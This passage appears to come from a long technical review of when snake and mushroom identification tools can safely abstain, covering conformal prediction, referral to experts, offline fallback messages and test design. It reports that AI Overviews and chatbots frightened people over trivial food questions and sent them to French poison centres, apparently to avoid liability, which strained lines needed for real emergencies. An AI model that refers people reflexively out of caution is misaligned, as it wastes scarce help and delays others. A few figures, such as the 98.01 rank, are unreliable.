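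A developer can instead calibrate each species separately, using only photos of that species. This gives every species its own 99% guarantee, but it needs enough photos for the threshold to exist. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives the condition:

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil \le n$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With 98 photos and $\alpha$ = 0.01, the rank is 98.01, which rounds up to 99, but there are only 98 scores. With 99 photos the rank is exactly 99, so the threshold is the highest score. Below 99 photos, the only way to guarantee 99% coverage is to put the species on every list. The minimum is 9 photos for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 999 for 99.9%.

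Few dangerous snakes have that many photos to spare. Durso and colleagues found more than 100 photos for only 153 of 566 medically important species, and a developer would want most of those for training. If even one dangerous local species falls below the limit, it appears on every list, so the tool can never give an all-harmless one. This is inconvenient, but nobody has enough photos to show how often the tool would miss that snake.

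### What happened with plants

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, measured the trade-off on two collections in which a few species have many photos and most have few. The collection from Pl@ntNet covers 1,081 species, and the one from iNaturalist covers 8,142. With a 90% target, the results were:

| Data and method | Species per list | Coverage over all photos | Average coverage per species | Species covered half the time or less |
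|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pl@ntNet, one threshold | 1.57 | 90.7% | 52.5% | 38.9% |
| Pl@ntNet, adjusted for rarity | 2.57 | 90.2% | 75.5% | 16.7% |
| Pl@ntNet, threshold per species | 780 | 91.2% | 97.6% | 0% |
| iNaturalist, one threshold | 10.9 | 90.2% | 84.9% | 5.8% |
| iNaturalist, adjusted for rarity | 11.3 | 90.0% | 87.5% | 4.2% |
| iNaturalist, threshold per species | 7,430 | 95.4% | 99.2% | 0% |

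With one threshold, the Pl@ntNet lists are short and meet the 90% target, but they do badly on 421 species. Separate thresholds fix this by listing most of the species in the collection every time, which is useless for identifying a plant. The calibration data had no photos of 105 of the Pl@ntNet species. The figures for rare plants are rough because 69% of the species had fewer than ten test photos.

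The rarity adjustment divides the model's probability for each species by that species' share of the training photos. A common plant with a probability of 90% and a 20% share gets 4.5, while a rare one with 1% and a 0.1% share gets 10, so the rare plant gets onto the list more easily. Ding and colleagues also multiplied this number by an extra weight for 33 plants at risk of extinction. Coverage of those plants improved, the lists grew only slightly, and coverage of the other plants didn't noticeably change. A snake tool could give the extra weight to dangerous species instead, which looks like one of the more promising ideas in this work.

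Better training helps too. In *Using Set Learning to Improve Set-Valued Classifiers on Long-tailed Data*, Kasa, Lowe and Taylor (2026) trained networks on groups of three photos, two of one species and one of another, to name the species that appeared twice. On Pl@ntNet data with a 90% target, average coverage per species rose from 56.1% to 67.0%, while the lists grew only from 3.1 species to 3.4.

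None of these changes guarantees a particular average coverage across species. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) provides a method that does. On 330 Pl@ntNet species, it reached an average coverage of 95% with 4.4 species per list, compared with 263 for separate thresholds. That is a big improvement for botanists, but it is less reassuring for snakebite, because a tool could average 95% across 330 species and still always miss one of them, such as a krait.

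### When the clinic's photos are different

Coverage can drop when a tool is used at a new hospital. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks on tissue images from three hospitals and tested them on images from two others, where coverage fell below the target. It also fell when they kept the original images and changed only the mix of healthy and cancerous tissue. In *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography* (2022), the lists of possible labels were longer for images from an outside hospital, which indicates more uncertainty, but they still missed the true label more often.

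The most dependable fix is to recalibrate with local images. Mehrtens and colleagues restored coverage with 1,000 images from the new hospitals. A rural clinic may never collect 1,000 identified snakes, so it may have to reweight the calibration photos it already has.

If only the mix of species has changed, the method from Bhattacharyya and colleagues can be adapted. Suppose 20% of the calibration photos show venomous snakes, and the tool misses the true species for 4% of venomous snakes and 0.25% of harmless ones. Its overall error rate is 1%. In a clinic where 60% of the snakes are venomous, it becomes

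$$0.6 \times 4\% + 0.4 \times 0.25\% = 2.5\%$$

The repair gives the venomous calibration photos 60% of the total weight and the harmless ones 40%. With 200 venomous photos and 800 harmless ones, each venomous photo weighs 0.3% and each harmless one 0.05%. The developer subtracts the largest single weight, 0.3%, from the 1% target. The threshold may then exclude calibration photos with a combined weight of up to 0.7%, such as two venomous and two harmless ones.

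Like the base-rate correction, this assumes that venomous snakes look the same in both places. Weighting each species separately avoids that assumption, but some species have no calibration photos. If those species make up more than 1% of the clinic's cases, a 99% list has to include every species the model covers.

A different weighting applies when the pictures have changed. If blurred photos make up 10% of the calibration data and 50% of the clinic's photos, each blurred calibration photo gets a weight of 5 and each sharp one 0.56. More generally, the weight for a photo $x$ is

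$$w(x) = \frac{\text{how common photos like } x \text{ are at the clinic}}{\text{how common they are in the calibration data}}$$

This weighting works only if the calibration data include some photos of every kind the clinic receives, because it can't make up for missing kinds, such as photos of crushed snakes on a hospital floor. It also assumes that a given photo is as likely to show a krait at the clinic as in the calibration data, which is false when the species mix has changed. A clinic where the species mix has changed and the photos are worse therefore can't rely on either kind of weighting alone.

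*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that coverage falls gradually as the exchangeability assumption fails. The loss in coverage is at most a weighted sum of the differences between the new case and the calibration cases, so small differences can reduce coverage only slightly. But a clinic would have trouble measuring those differences without plenty of its own identified photos.

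### Limiting false reassurance directly

Ordinary conformal prediction treats all omissions alike, so leaving a krait off the list counts the same as leaving off a wolf snake. Conformal risk control lets the developer choose which error to limit, though it still requires exchangeability. According to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), it can control the average of any bounded loss that moves in only one direction as the developer adjusts a setting.

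For a snake tool, the loss could be 1 when the tool calls a dangerous snake harmless and 0 otherwise. The setting would be the highest total probability of danger at which the tool still answers "harmless". A higher setting can only add cases of false reassurance, so the loss moves in one direction as required. The developer picks the highest setting for which

$$\frac{\text{false reassurances among the calibration photos} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

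With 999 photos and a limit of 0.5%, the setting may produce at most four false reassurances.

This limits false reassurance to five in every 1,000 photos received, but the error rate among "harmless" answers can be higher. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that standard risk control doesn't cover the error rate among answered cases. If the tool answers "harmless" for 400 of the 1,000 photos, up to 1.25% of those answers could be wrong.

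Calibrating on dangerous snakes alone gives a limit that is easier to apply in a clinic. Suppose the tool calls no more than 1% of dangerous snakes harmless. In a clinic where 300 of 1,000 snakes are dangerous, it would wrongly clear up to three. If it also clears all 700 harmless snakes, up to about 0.4% of the snakes it clears would be dangerous. If 600 of the 1,000 were dangerous, it would wrongly clear up to six, and that share would rise to about 1.5%. A clinic can do this calculation with its own numbers, but its mix of dangerous species must still be similar to the mix in the calibration photos.

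Newer methods directly control the error rate among answered cases. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) sets targets for both the answer rate and the risk among answered cases. The guarantee does not cover cases the model rejects, which need human review or another model.

Even a guarantee about the selected cases can mislead when very few are selected. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) deals with picking out low-risk cancer patients, a decision much like releasing a snakebite patient. It describes a situation in which every patient a method selected as low risk went on to have the bad outcome. The method's average error rate could still look acceptable, because a group of patients from which it selects nobody counts as having no errors. The paper proposes selecting nobody when the data are too weak.

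Conformal methods don't necessarily make better decisions than an ordinary threshold. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) compared the two on passport-style photos, where the system could accept a photo, reject it or ask for a new one. The ordinary threshold, a version of Chow's rule tuned on the calibration data, wrongly rejected 2.7% of acceptable photos and asked for a retake in 9.6% of cases. Conformal prediction with a separate threshold for each class wrongly rejected 3.9% of acceptable photos and asked for a retake in 10.4% of cases. Conformal prediction gives developers a guarantee, but they should still compare its error rates with those of a simple threshold.

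### Species that aren't on the model's list

The basic guarantee fails for a species missing from the training data, because the list can contain only species the tool was trained on. If we run the three-species model from earlier on a cobra, all three of its species pass the 0.3% cutoff, and all three are harmless. Lowering $\alpha$ doesn't help, because no cutoff can add the cobra to the list.

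Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, show that if a share $u$ of new cases belongs to species missing from all the labelled data, coverage can fall to $1-\alpha-u$ and cannot exceed $1-u$. With a 99% target and 5% of cases from new species, coverage is between 94% and 95%. Coverage can fall short in this way even when the data are exchangeable, since an unbiased sample can easily miss a rare species.

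They estimate the chance of a new species from the number of species that appear exactly once in the data, an idea from the statisticians Good and Turing. If 30 species have a single photo among 999, the estimate is 30/999, or about 3%. Many one-off species suggest that others are still missing. To test whether the next photo shows a new species, they use a slightly larger number:

$$\psi_0 = \frac{M_1 + 1}{n + 1}$$

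where $M_1$ is the number of species seen once. Here it is 3.1%. If $\psi_0$ is above the error rate reserved for this test, the method adds a "joker" to the list, which stands for every species not yet seen. Suppose the developer divides the 1% error rate equally, with 0.5% for the test and 0.5% for the list. Then 3.1% is too high, and every list gets a joker. With 999 photos, the method could leave it out only if at most four species appeared once. A refined version also uses the photo itself, so it can drop the joker for animals that look clearly familiar.

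In a snake tool, the joker has to count as dangerous, so that a list of two wolf snakes and a joker is mixed and the tool refers the patient. The developer must also keep photos of untrained species in the calibration data, because deleting them would make new species look rarer than they are. The method still assumes exchangeability. If a developer calibrates a tool in India and offers it in Kenya, the number of species that appear only once in the Indian data doesn't indicate how many Kenyan species are missing from it.

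A simpler test uses one of the detectors that measure how unfamiliar a photo looks. The developer runs the detector on 999 photos of known species and counts how many look at least as unfamiliar as the new photo. If the count is 49 or fewer, the tool flags the new photo as unknown. By the same ranking argument, it will flag at most 5% of known snakes. But this limits only false alarms, so an unknown krait that closely resembles a known snake can still pass.

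### Does any tool use this in patient care?

A literature search found no published snake, mushroom or plant identification tool that uses conformal prediction to decide when to abstain in patient care. Ding and colleagues used photos from Pl@ntNet, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues list applying their own method in the Pl@ntNet app as future work. *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies prediction sets to plants, but for weeding fields.

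The closest use of conformal prediction is in *What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (2025), which describes a system that identifies species from images and genetic data. The system uses conformal prediction to determine when the image model should abstain, and it uses the more expensive genetic data only in those cases. A similar arrangement could suit mushroom poisoning, because a laboratory can test the DNA of leftovers when a photo isn't enough. In an emergency, though, doctors would have to start treatment before the result came back.

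Collecting the calibration photos could take years for an uncommon species. The poison centre in Bangkok receives about 1,500 snakebite calls a year. If every call came with a photo and a confirmed species, the centre would have 999 calibration photos in eight months, but it would need more than six years to collect 99 photos of a species that accounts for 1% of calls.

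## Who takes over when the tool declines, and what if nobody can?

When a tool declines, the case could go to a poison centre, whose staff can already take calls even though the centre may need years to collect enough photos to calibrate a tool. It could also go to hobbyists in an online group, doctors on a toxicology hotline or the herpetologists behind a few apps. These groups differ greatly in speed, accuracy and what they can do for a patient.

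### Hobbyists, herpetologists and hotlines

Online groups identify snakes quickly. *Crowdsourcing snake identification with online communities of professional herpetologists* (Durso, Bolon and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-day contest in which 1,027 people from 49 countries identified snakes from photos of 100 species. Participants saw where each photo came from and could skip any photo. The median answer took 17 seconds, and 95% of answers took no more than 125 seconds. These times exclude the wait for someone to notice a post, but Facebook groups usually reply within a few minutes.

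Accuracy varied enormously among the 250 most active participants:

| Participants | Correct species | Correct genus | Correct on whether the snake is medically important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 68% | 79% | 86% |
| Middle fifth | 30% | 44% | 52% |
| Bottom fifth | 12% | 20% | 29% |
| All 250 | 35% | 48% | 55% |

The bottom fifth did worse than a coin toss on danger, probably because skipped photos counted as wrong.

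Participants mistook snakes from dangerous genera for harmless ones 1% to 20% of the time, depending on the genus. The rate was 2% for rattlesnakes and 18% for kraits, for which the most common harmless answer was a wolf snake. Participants had to identify snakes from around the world but did much better with those from their own region, so an Indian herpetologist would probably recognise far more kraits than this group did.

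Voting doesn't solve the problem. Only 35% of the photos got the right species name from most participants, and for 16% the most common answer was wrong. In the worst case, 57 of 79 answers misidentified a Mojave rattlesnake as another rattlesnake species. Disagreement is a useful warning, since photos that most people got wrong drew about 25 different answers on average and easy ones about ten. But the Mojave rattlesnake drew only eight, so a crowd can also agree on a mistake. Durso and colleagues suggest weighting each answer by the person's expertise, which a contest like theirs could measure.

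A hotline can advise on the patient as well as the snake. Malaysia's Remote Envenomation Consultancy Services (RECS) began as a voluntary service run by a small group of emergency physicians. According to the Malaysian Society on Toxinology (MST), RECS now has consultants from several South-East Asian countries. It says they must be medical specialists with training in snakebite, marine stings and mushroom poisoning. Doctors and pharmacists can reach them around the clock, mostly through WhatsApp groups.

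Qamruddin, Safferi and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency, geographical distribution and outcomes of pit viper bites in Malaysia*, counted 3,375 snake injuries among the service's consultations from 2017 to 2020. In 57% of them, nobody identified the snake. The consultants could still help, because they also work from symptoms, blood tests and the spread of swelling. On that basis, 142 of the 1,912 patients with an unidentified snake received antivenom for pit vipers. Two patients received cobra antivenom before their doctors contacted RECS, and the appropriate pit viper antivenom afterwards.

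The pattern was similar for cobras. Ismail, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *The frequency, clinical characteristics and outcomes of Naja species related injuries*, found 512 cobra cases among 4,474 consultations from 2020 to 2023. In 184 of these, the consultants identified the snake as a cobra but not its species. This hardly mattered, because Malaysia's two cobra species need the same treatment. Patients had often killed the snake and thrown it away without taking a picture.

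Outcomes in both groups were mostly good, with no deaths among 523 confirmed pit viper bites and four among the cobra cases. But neither study compares these patients with others whose doctors didn't consult RECS, so the service's contribution is unknown. Cobra patients who needed antivenom got it a median of 12 hours after reaching hospital, which could reflect symptoms that developed slowly, late requests for advice or distant antivenom supplies. *A Mobile-Based Clinical Decision Support Model Design for Remote Snakebite Management Consultation* notes that phone calls and text messages make patient data hard to analyse.

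A few apps connect the public with experts. The review by Hosemann and colleagues, *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms*, lists Snakepedia, a field guide with expert support for the Indian state of Kerala, and ASI Snakes, which offers expert identification in southern Africa. Each has about 100,000 downloads. The reviewers tested only AI tools, so the review has no figures for how quickly or accurately these experts reply.

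Poison centres handle every kind of poisoning, so snakes and mushrooms are a small part of their work. The Paris centre deals with 40,000 cases a year and works with ambulance crews and emergency departments. *Digital Toxicology Teleconsultation for Adult Poisoning Cases in Saudi Hospitals* describes a national service that hospitals consult online. Staff at these centres know how to treat a patient but may have to ask someone else to identify the animal.

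### When is the person the better judge?

The simplest way to use these people is to send them every photo on which the tool is unsure. Learning to defer is a method that also takes account of how good the available person is. In the standard version, which Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out, the tool hands over photo $x$ when

$$P(\text{expert is right} \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_i p_i$$

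The right-hand side is the tool's probability for its top species. Developers train the two parts together, using photos with both a confirmed species and an expert's answer, so that the tool learns which photos the expert tends to get right. Here is how the rule differs from an 80% confidence threshold on three invented photos:

| Photo | Tool is right | Expert is right | Confidence threshold | Learning to defer |
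|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred krait or wolf snake | 55% | 85% | Refer | Refer |
| Snake from a region the expert doesn't know | 60% | 40% | Refer | Tool answers |
| Local cobra in an unusual colour | 90% | 97% | Tool answers | Refer |

Under the rule, the tool answers for the second photo because it is the better of two poor judges, even though it is wrong 40% of the time. That error rate may be acceptable for sorting holiday pictures, but a snakebite tool needs another option, which is to trust neither judge and treat the bite as dangerous.

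The rule also counts all mistakes equally. Take the release example again, with a 3% chance of danger, 1,000 units for a missed dangerous snake and 5 for sending the patient to hospital. Suppose that an expert looks at the photo first and clears any snake that seems harmless. If the expert mistakes a share $m$ of dangerous snakes for harmless ones and never raises a false alarm, the expected cost is

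$$0.03 \times \left[\,1000m + 5(1-m)\,\right]$$

This is below 5 only if $m$ is less than about 16%. The contest participants mistook kraits for harmless snakes 18% of the time, so asking them would do more harm than not asking. A good local herpetologist's error rate would be well below 16%. But the calculation leaves out the expert's time, and official advice is to go to hospital anyway, so an expert is most useful for helping the hospital choose an antivenom or decide how long to watch the patient.

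Newer versions of the method choose among several experts and apply a penalty for each consultation. In one test in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer and an extra 0.05 for asking an expert, before rescaling. Given three groups of people, the program learned to send blurry pictures of everyday objects to the more suitable ones, whose answers were more accurate than those of experts chosen at random. A snake service could use the same idea to send photos from Africa to African herpetologists.

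Experts also get tired. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. They built a tool that tracks whether an expert's recent answers were right and refers fewer cases when the expert's accuracy drops. It did better than standard learning to defer, but the experts in the tests were simulated. Tracking accuracy would be harder in a snake identification service, because the species is often never confirmed.

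Handing a case over completely can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows that when a person and a model each have part of the evidence, combining that evidence can work better than even a perfect choice between their two answers. In a snakebite case, the tool has the snake's scale pattern, while the doctor can see the patient's drooping eyelids. The tool should therefore pass on the photo, the location and its list of candidate species. The doctor might record an opinion before opening the list, so that the tool's guess doesn't influence the examination.

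### Do people make good use of a list or a refusal?

Some evidence suggests that lists help. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people who saw a prediction set made more accurate choices than people who saw a single label. It also describes a method that builds the sets differently and raised people's accuracy further. These results are encouraging for a doctor choosing between two antivenoms, but they are a weaker guide to what a frightened person at the roadside would do, because that person may pick the most comforting name on the list.

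No published experiment appears to have tested what bitten people do when a snake app doesn't name the snake, or how often they act on a wrong name. In news reports, the young woman in the Jordan Valley trusted a wrong name, and the university official in Southern Leyte doubted one.

Abstention could increase over-reliance. If a tool abstains on the hard photos and is nearly always right about the others, its users get little practice in doubting it. They may then believe its few dangerous mistakes, because it names the snake confidently and they have often seen it abstain on other photos. This is a reason to show the same instruction to go to hospital after a bite whether or not the tool names the snake.

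People don't abstain much either. In the contest, the 250 most active participants skipped 13% of the photos. They got the species right in half of the photos they answered.

### Ten expert hours a day

Referral uses up the time of people who are already scarce. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes learning to defer as a trade-off between prediction errors and the cost of human intervention, and that cost is easy to underestimate. Suppose a tool receives 200 photos a day, declines 30% of them and refers each one to an expert who spends 10 minutes on it:

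$$200 \times 0.30 \times 10 \text{ minutes} = 600 \text{ minutes} = 10 \text{ hours}$$

That is more than a full day's work for one person, seven days a week. RECS averaged about three consultations a day from 2020 to 2023, so 60 a day would be roughly 20 times its load.

Waiting times rise much faster than the workload. If cases arrive at random and one expert is always on duty, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

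$$\text{wait} = \text{minutes per case} \times \frac{b}{2(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the share of the day the expert is busy.

| Photos declined | Cases a day | Expert hours a day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 3.3 | 1 minute |
| 30% | 60 | 10 | 4 minutes |
| 50% | 100 | 16.7 | 11 minutes |
| 70% | 140 | 23.3 | Nearly 3 hours |

Even the four-minute wait is optimistic. Keeping one expert on duty day and night takes at least five people working 40 hours a week. Cases also cluster. If 24 of the 60 arrive between six and ten in the evening, they fill all four hours of the expert's time, and a queue forms if they arrive unevenly.

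Most of this load is avoidable because many refusals don't need an expert. A hiker who has photographed an unfamiliar snake can leave it alone, and a forager can throw the mushroom away. The tool should begin by checking with the user whether anyone has been bitten or has eaten any of the mushroom. If the answer is no in 50 of the 60 cases, the other ten take 100 minutes.

Separating photo identification from patient care would also help, so that toxicologists don't have to spend time on photos that don't affect anyone's health. At 17 seconds a photo, a herpetologist could look at all 60 in 17 minutes. The rest of the 10 minutes is spent on the patient's history, treatment advice and records, which only a clinician can handle.

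### The French switchboards

Automatic referral strained French poison centres in 2026. Jérôme Langrand, who heads the Paris centre, told Agence France-Presse that calls surged after Google launched AI Overviews in France on 23 July, with increases of over 100%. In July and August, calls rose by 22% in Toulouse, 33% in Lyon, 51% in Bordeaux and 78% in Marseille. By late November, the head of the Marseille centre reported a rise of 140%. *Pourquoi les centres antipoison sont submergés d'appels depuis plusieurs mois ?* (Korvaul, 2026) reports 250 to 300 calls a day in Toulouse, up from about 100.

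Many of the calls were about food, not species. People asked about a yoghurt one day past its date, a salad that had contained a slug, or a pancake left out of the fridge. Some apologised for calling about something they thought trivial, but said the AI had frightened them and given them the number. According to Korvaul, the tools automatically send people to an emergency line because their developers want to avoid legal liability.

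The link with AI is more convincing here than it was for the mushroom poisonings. In Paris, at least half of callers mention consulting Google, ChatGPT or a similar tool. If calls have doubled, those callers could account for the whole increase. Some of them would presumably have called anyway, so AI may explain somewhat less than that.

The extra calls can endanger other patients. The Marseille centre has a single phone line, which intensive care doctors also use when a patient in a coma urgently needs an antidote. The centre gets about 40 calls an hour between 6.30 and 10 pm and has one person on duty at night. In October the centres' association asked the health ministry for an extra €2 million a year.

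One idea under discussion is a recorded message asking callers without symptoms to ring back during office hours. That would suit the yoghurt call, but it would be dangerous for someone who has eaten a death cap and may feel well for eight hours or more. The message would need an exception for wild mushrooms and for bites. Yophy (2026), in *Google et ChatGPT*, likewise stresses that the overload shouldn't discourage anyone who really suspects poisoning from calling.

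Adding "contact your poison centre" to every refusal would be a mistake. Before a tool refers anyone to a service, its developer should ask the service how many cases it can take, agree with it on which cases to send, and have a second service ready for when the line is busy.

### A clinic with no herpetologist

In many of the places where snakebite kills the most people, only the second destination is available. A rural clinic might have one nurse, a weak phone signal and two vials of antivenom, with the nearest herpetologist in another country. The nurse may not recognise the snake either. In *A country-wide survey of knowledge and practice*, Sri Lankan midwives identified, on average, fewer than half of the snakes in clear photographs, and fewer than a third knew that sea snakes are venomous.

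A farmer has been bitten at dusk, and a relative has photographed the snake. The tool can't identify it. The fallback then has five parts:

1. **An offline message.** The phone shows an action and no species name. The text is stored on the phone, so it appears without a signal.
2. **A presumption of danger.** The family and the nurse treat the bite as possibly venomous, keep the limb still and leave the snake alone.
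3. **Examination.** The nurse checks breathing, eyelids, bleeding and swelling, runs the 20-minute clotting test and repeats the checks.
4. **A queued photo.** The phone sends the picture to an expert as soon as it finds a signal.
5. **Transport with a call ahead.** Someone rings the hospital to ask whether it has antivenom and can help a patient breathe.

These steps overlap. A patient whose eyelids are drooping should leave at once, and nobody should wait for a photo to upload. A short text message often gets through when a picture doesn't, so the phone should first send the time of the bite, the symptoms and the destination. If the connection is too slow for the whole photo, the phone can send just the part showing the snake, at full resolution.

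Calling ahead to check that a hospital has antivenom can matter as much as identifying the species. When the only antivenom is hours away, as it was in Southern Leyte, a family that drives to the wrong hospital may double the delay. Some Indian apps list hospitals with antivenom, but an offline list is useful only if someone keeps it up to date. One such app for Kerala had about 500 downloads when Hosemann and colleagues reviewed it.

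Anyone who has eaten an unidentified mushroom should call a poison centre or go to hospital without waiting for symptoms, and take any leftovers with them.

Little of this rests on trials:

| Part of the fallback | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Going to hospital, keeping still, presuming danger | Guidance, based mostly on observational studies and expert opinion |
| Repeated examination and the clotting test | Guidance, with studies of the test's accuracy |
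| Adrenaline before antivenom, if the clinic gives any | A trial with 1,007 patients in Sri Lanka |
| Sending a photo to an expert | Guidance, with Malaysian case records that lack a comparison group |
| The offline message and its wording, the queue, the call ahead | Reasoning |

### Words that reassure by accident

The message has to work for someone who is frightened, in pain and perhaps looking for a reason to stay at home. It might read: "Treat this bite as possibly venomous. Go to [hospital] now. Keep the bitten limb still. Stay away from the snake."

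The order of first-aid advice matters. *Snakebite Advice and Counseling From Artificial Intelligence* (Altamimi, Altamimi and colleagues, 2023) reports that an early version of ChatGPT, when asked about snakebite, gave accurate first-aid advice but listed it without priorities. Altamimi and colleagues warned that patients might follow some items and neglect others. Hosemann and colleagues found a similar fault in apps that present emergency advice as long, unstructured PDFs. A recorded voice in the local language would help people who can't read the text.

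After a bite, the message must never include:

- "harmless", "non-venomous" or "no dangerous snake found"
- a tentative name, such as "possibly a wolf snake"
- a percentage
- "unknown species" or "no match" without an instruction
- advice to wait for symptoms, a better photo or an expert's reply

A user could reasonably take "unknown" as good news rather than as a neutral answer. People expect a tool to recognise a well-known dangerous snake such as a cobra, so if it doesn't, they may conclude that the snake isn't one. Sometimes they would be partly right. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 biting snakes are dangerous, and the tool answers "unknown" for 15% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the harmless ones. It then gives that answer for 45 dangerous snakes and 210 harmless ones, so the chance of danger after an "unknown" falls from 30% to about 18%. That is still about 35 times the 0.5% threshold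 for releasing a patient.

If the tool's training photos lacked the local kraits, the percentages might be reversed. "Unknown" would then cover 90 dangerous snakes and 105 harmless ones, and the chance of danger would rise to 46%. The user sees "unknown" in both cases and cannot tell which applies.

Giving no response has the same problem and also causes delay, because a loading screen gives the family a reason to wait. The tool should therefore show the instruction as soon as the user reports a bite, before it analyses the photo, so that the family is already on its way if the analysis fails.

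### Who pays for the journey?

Developers can easily advise every bitten person to go to hospital, because someone else pays for it. *The epidemiology of snakebites, treatment-seeking behaviour, and snakebite management*, a survey in Gabon, found a median treatment cost of $132 among patients who reported one. Only about half of those who had sought treatment gave a figure, so the true median could be quite different. Still, a bill that size could force a poor family to sell an animal or borrow money, and where most snakes are harmless, most families would do so for a bite that needed no treatment. A small hospital would also have to find beds for these patients.

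Going to a hospital does not always save the patient. Five of the 176 people in the Gabon survey died. One treated herself at home, two stopped elsewhere before reaching a hospital, and two went straight to one.

The best reply to this objection is that a tool can rank patients by urgency without telling any of them to stay at home. Suppose the clinic has one motorbike and three bitten patients. One has drooping eyelids, one has no symptoms but a photo that looks like a cobra, and one has no symptoms and a photo the tool can't read. The motorbike should take them in that order. Symptoms count for more than the photo because they show what the venom is already doing. The third patient stays under observation at the clinic and moves up the list if anything changes.

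A patient ranked low for transport can end up being treated as cleared if the motorbike doesn't come back. The tool should therefore give each rank a schedule, such as a repeat examination every hour and another call for transport after two hours. Local clinicians would have to set these times, and nobody has tested such a scheme with a photo tool.

Ranking also doesn't reduce a family's bill when the bite turns out to be harmless. That requires cheaper or closer treatment. *Effectiveness, safety, and implementation outcomes of a decentralization program to deliver antivenoms* (Monteiro, Murta and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to bring treatment closer in the Brazilian Amazon. Patients there used to get wound care and painkillers at a local health post and then travel to a hospital for antivenom. The programme trained the staff of four Indigenous health centres to give antivenom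 themselves, based on the patient's signs and the circumstances of the bite.

The share of patients who received antivenom within six hours rose from 40.8% to 75.8%. Three of the 125 patients treated under the programme had a mild skin reaction, and none of the three needed a hospital transfer. One patient died, compared with five of 125 before, but these numbers are too small to show that the programme saved lives. The comparison also had no control group, and the earlier period included the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have slowed travel and treatment. Still, the rise in timely treatment is large, and one would expect it after moving the antivenom nearer to the patients.

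The four centres already had a constant electricity supply to keep the antivenom cold, a full-time doctor and a way to transfer severe cases. The imaginary clinic has no such electricity supply or doctor, and perhaps only the motorbike for transfers. Money for a refrigerator, a doctor and a reliable vehicle would probably help its patients more than a better classifier would.

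## How should such a tool be tested before anyone relies on it?

A clinic that already has antivenom, a refrigerator and a vehicle may still want a photo tool, but it needs evidence that the tool works on patients like its own. No published test provides this evidence, though the one by Manna and colleagues came close. A test is useful only if the tool could fail it, so researchers should finalize the model, its threshold for abstaining and the pass mark before they open any test photos.

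### Start with every patient

The test should use consecutive cases, meaning everyone with a suspected bite or mushroom poisoning who contacts a hospital or poison centre during a set period, because researchers who pick their photos tend to pick clear ones. It should also count people without a photo. If only 200 of 1,000 patients have a photo, a tool that answers for 90% of photos can help at most 18% of patients.

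The test should keep photos that are blurred, that show only part of a snake, or that show only the grass after the snake has left. If a photo shows no animal, any species name the tool gives should count as an error.

Someone who hasn't seen the tool's answer also has to establish what the snake was. This is often the weakest step. *From fangs to antidotes*, a review of snakebite research in the Eastern Mediterranean, found that the snake was identified in only 87 of 196 records, and 32 of those 87 didn't include the method. The most common method was examining the snake's body (19 records), but almost as many records (18) relied on a description or identification by the victim or a witness, which isn't good enough to grade a tool against.

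An enzyme immunoassay that detects venom can sometimes confirm the species without the snake. According to *The role of antimicrobial prophylaxis in the management of snakebite*, two Brazilian studies of 437 bites by *Bothrops* vipers confirmed the species this way in 187 cases, and from physical evidence in another 91. Because the assay needs venom to detect, a test that accepted only cases confirmed this way would leave out dry bites and bites by harmless snakes. For mushrooms, leftovers can confirm the species.

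Cases that nobody can confirm should stay in the results. Suppose a tool answers "harmless" for 200 patients, and experts confirm 120 harmless snakes but can't identify the other 80. The error rate among those answers could be anything from 0% to 40%. Following the patients narrows the range a little, since one who develops paralysis was clearly not bitten by a harmless snake. Staying well is much weaker evidence that the snake was harmless, because venomous snakes sometimes bite without injecting venom.

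Testing on consecutive cases measures the tool's performance on this year's local snakes. To measure its performance on other snakes, the developer also has to keep whole species, regions and years out of the training data. Splitting the photos at random is not enough, because two pictures of the same snake on the same hospital floor can end up one in the training set and one in the test set. Outside testers can't control what goes into a commercial chatbot's training data, so they need unpublished photos taken after the model's release.

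### Two tools with the same accuracy

Suppose two tools each receive photos from 1,000 bites, 300 of them by dangerous snakes, and both name the right species 900 times. These results are invented:

| What to report | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct species, out of all photos | 90% | 90% |
| Answer rate | 92% | 100% |
| Wrong names among the answers | 20 of 920 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Dangerous snakes called harmless | 3 of 300 | 30 of 300 |
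| Kraits called harmless | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Snakes of untrained species flagged as unknown | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Wait for a human answer after a referral | Median 12 minutes; 8 of 80 never answered | No referrals |
| Patients with dangerous bites who reached hospital | 294 of 300 | 276 of 300 |

The accuracy figure shows none of the differences between the two tools. Tool B gives ten times as many false reassurances as Tool A. But the results for each species show that all three of Tool A's misses were kraits, which is reason enough not to use it where kraits are common.

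Testers can't fill in the last two rows from a set of photos. They have to time the referrals, including those no expert ever answered, and phone the patients afterwards to ask what they did.

### Six hundred dangerous snakes

If a tool calls none of $n$ dangerous snakes harmless, its true miss rate may still be above zero. The upper 95% limit is the miss rate $p$ at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

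$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

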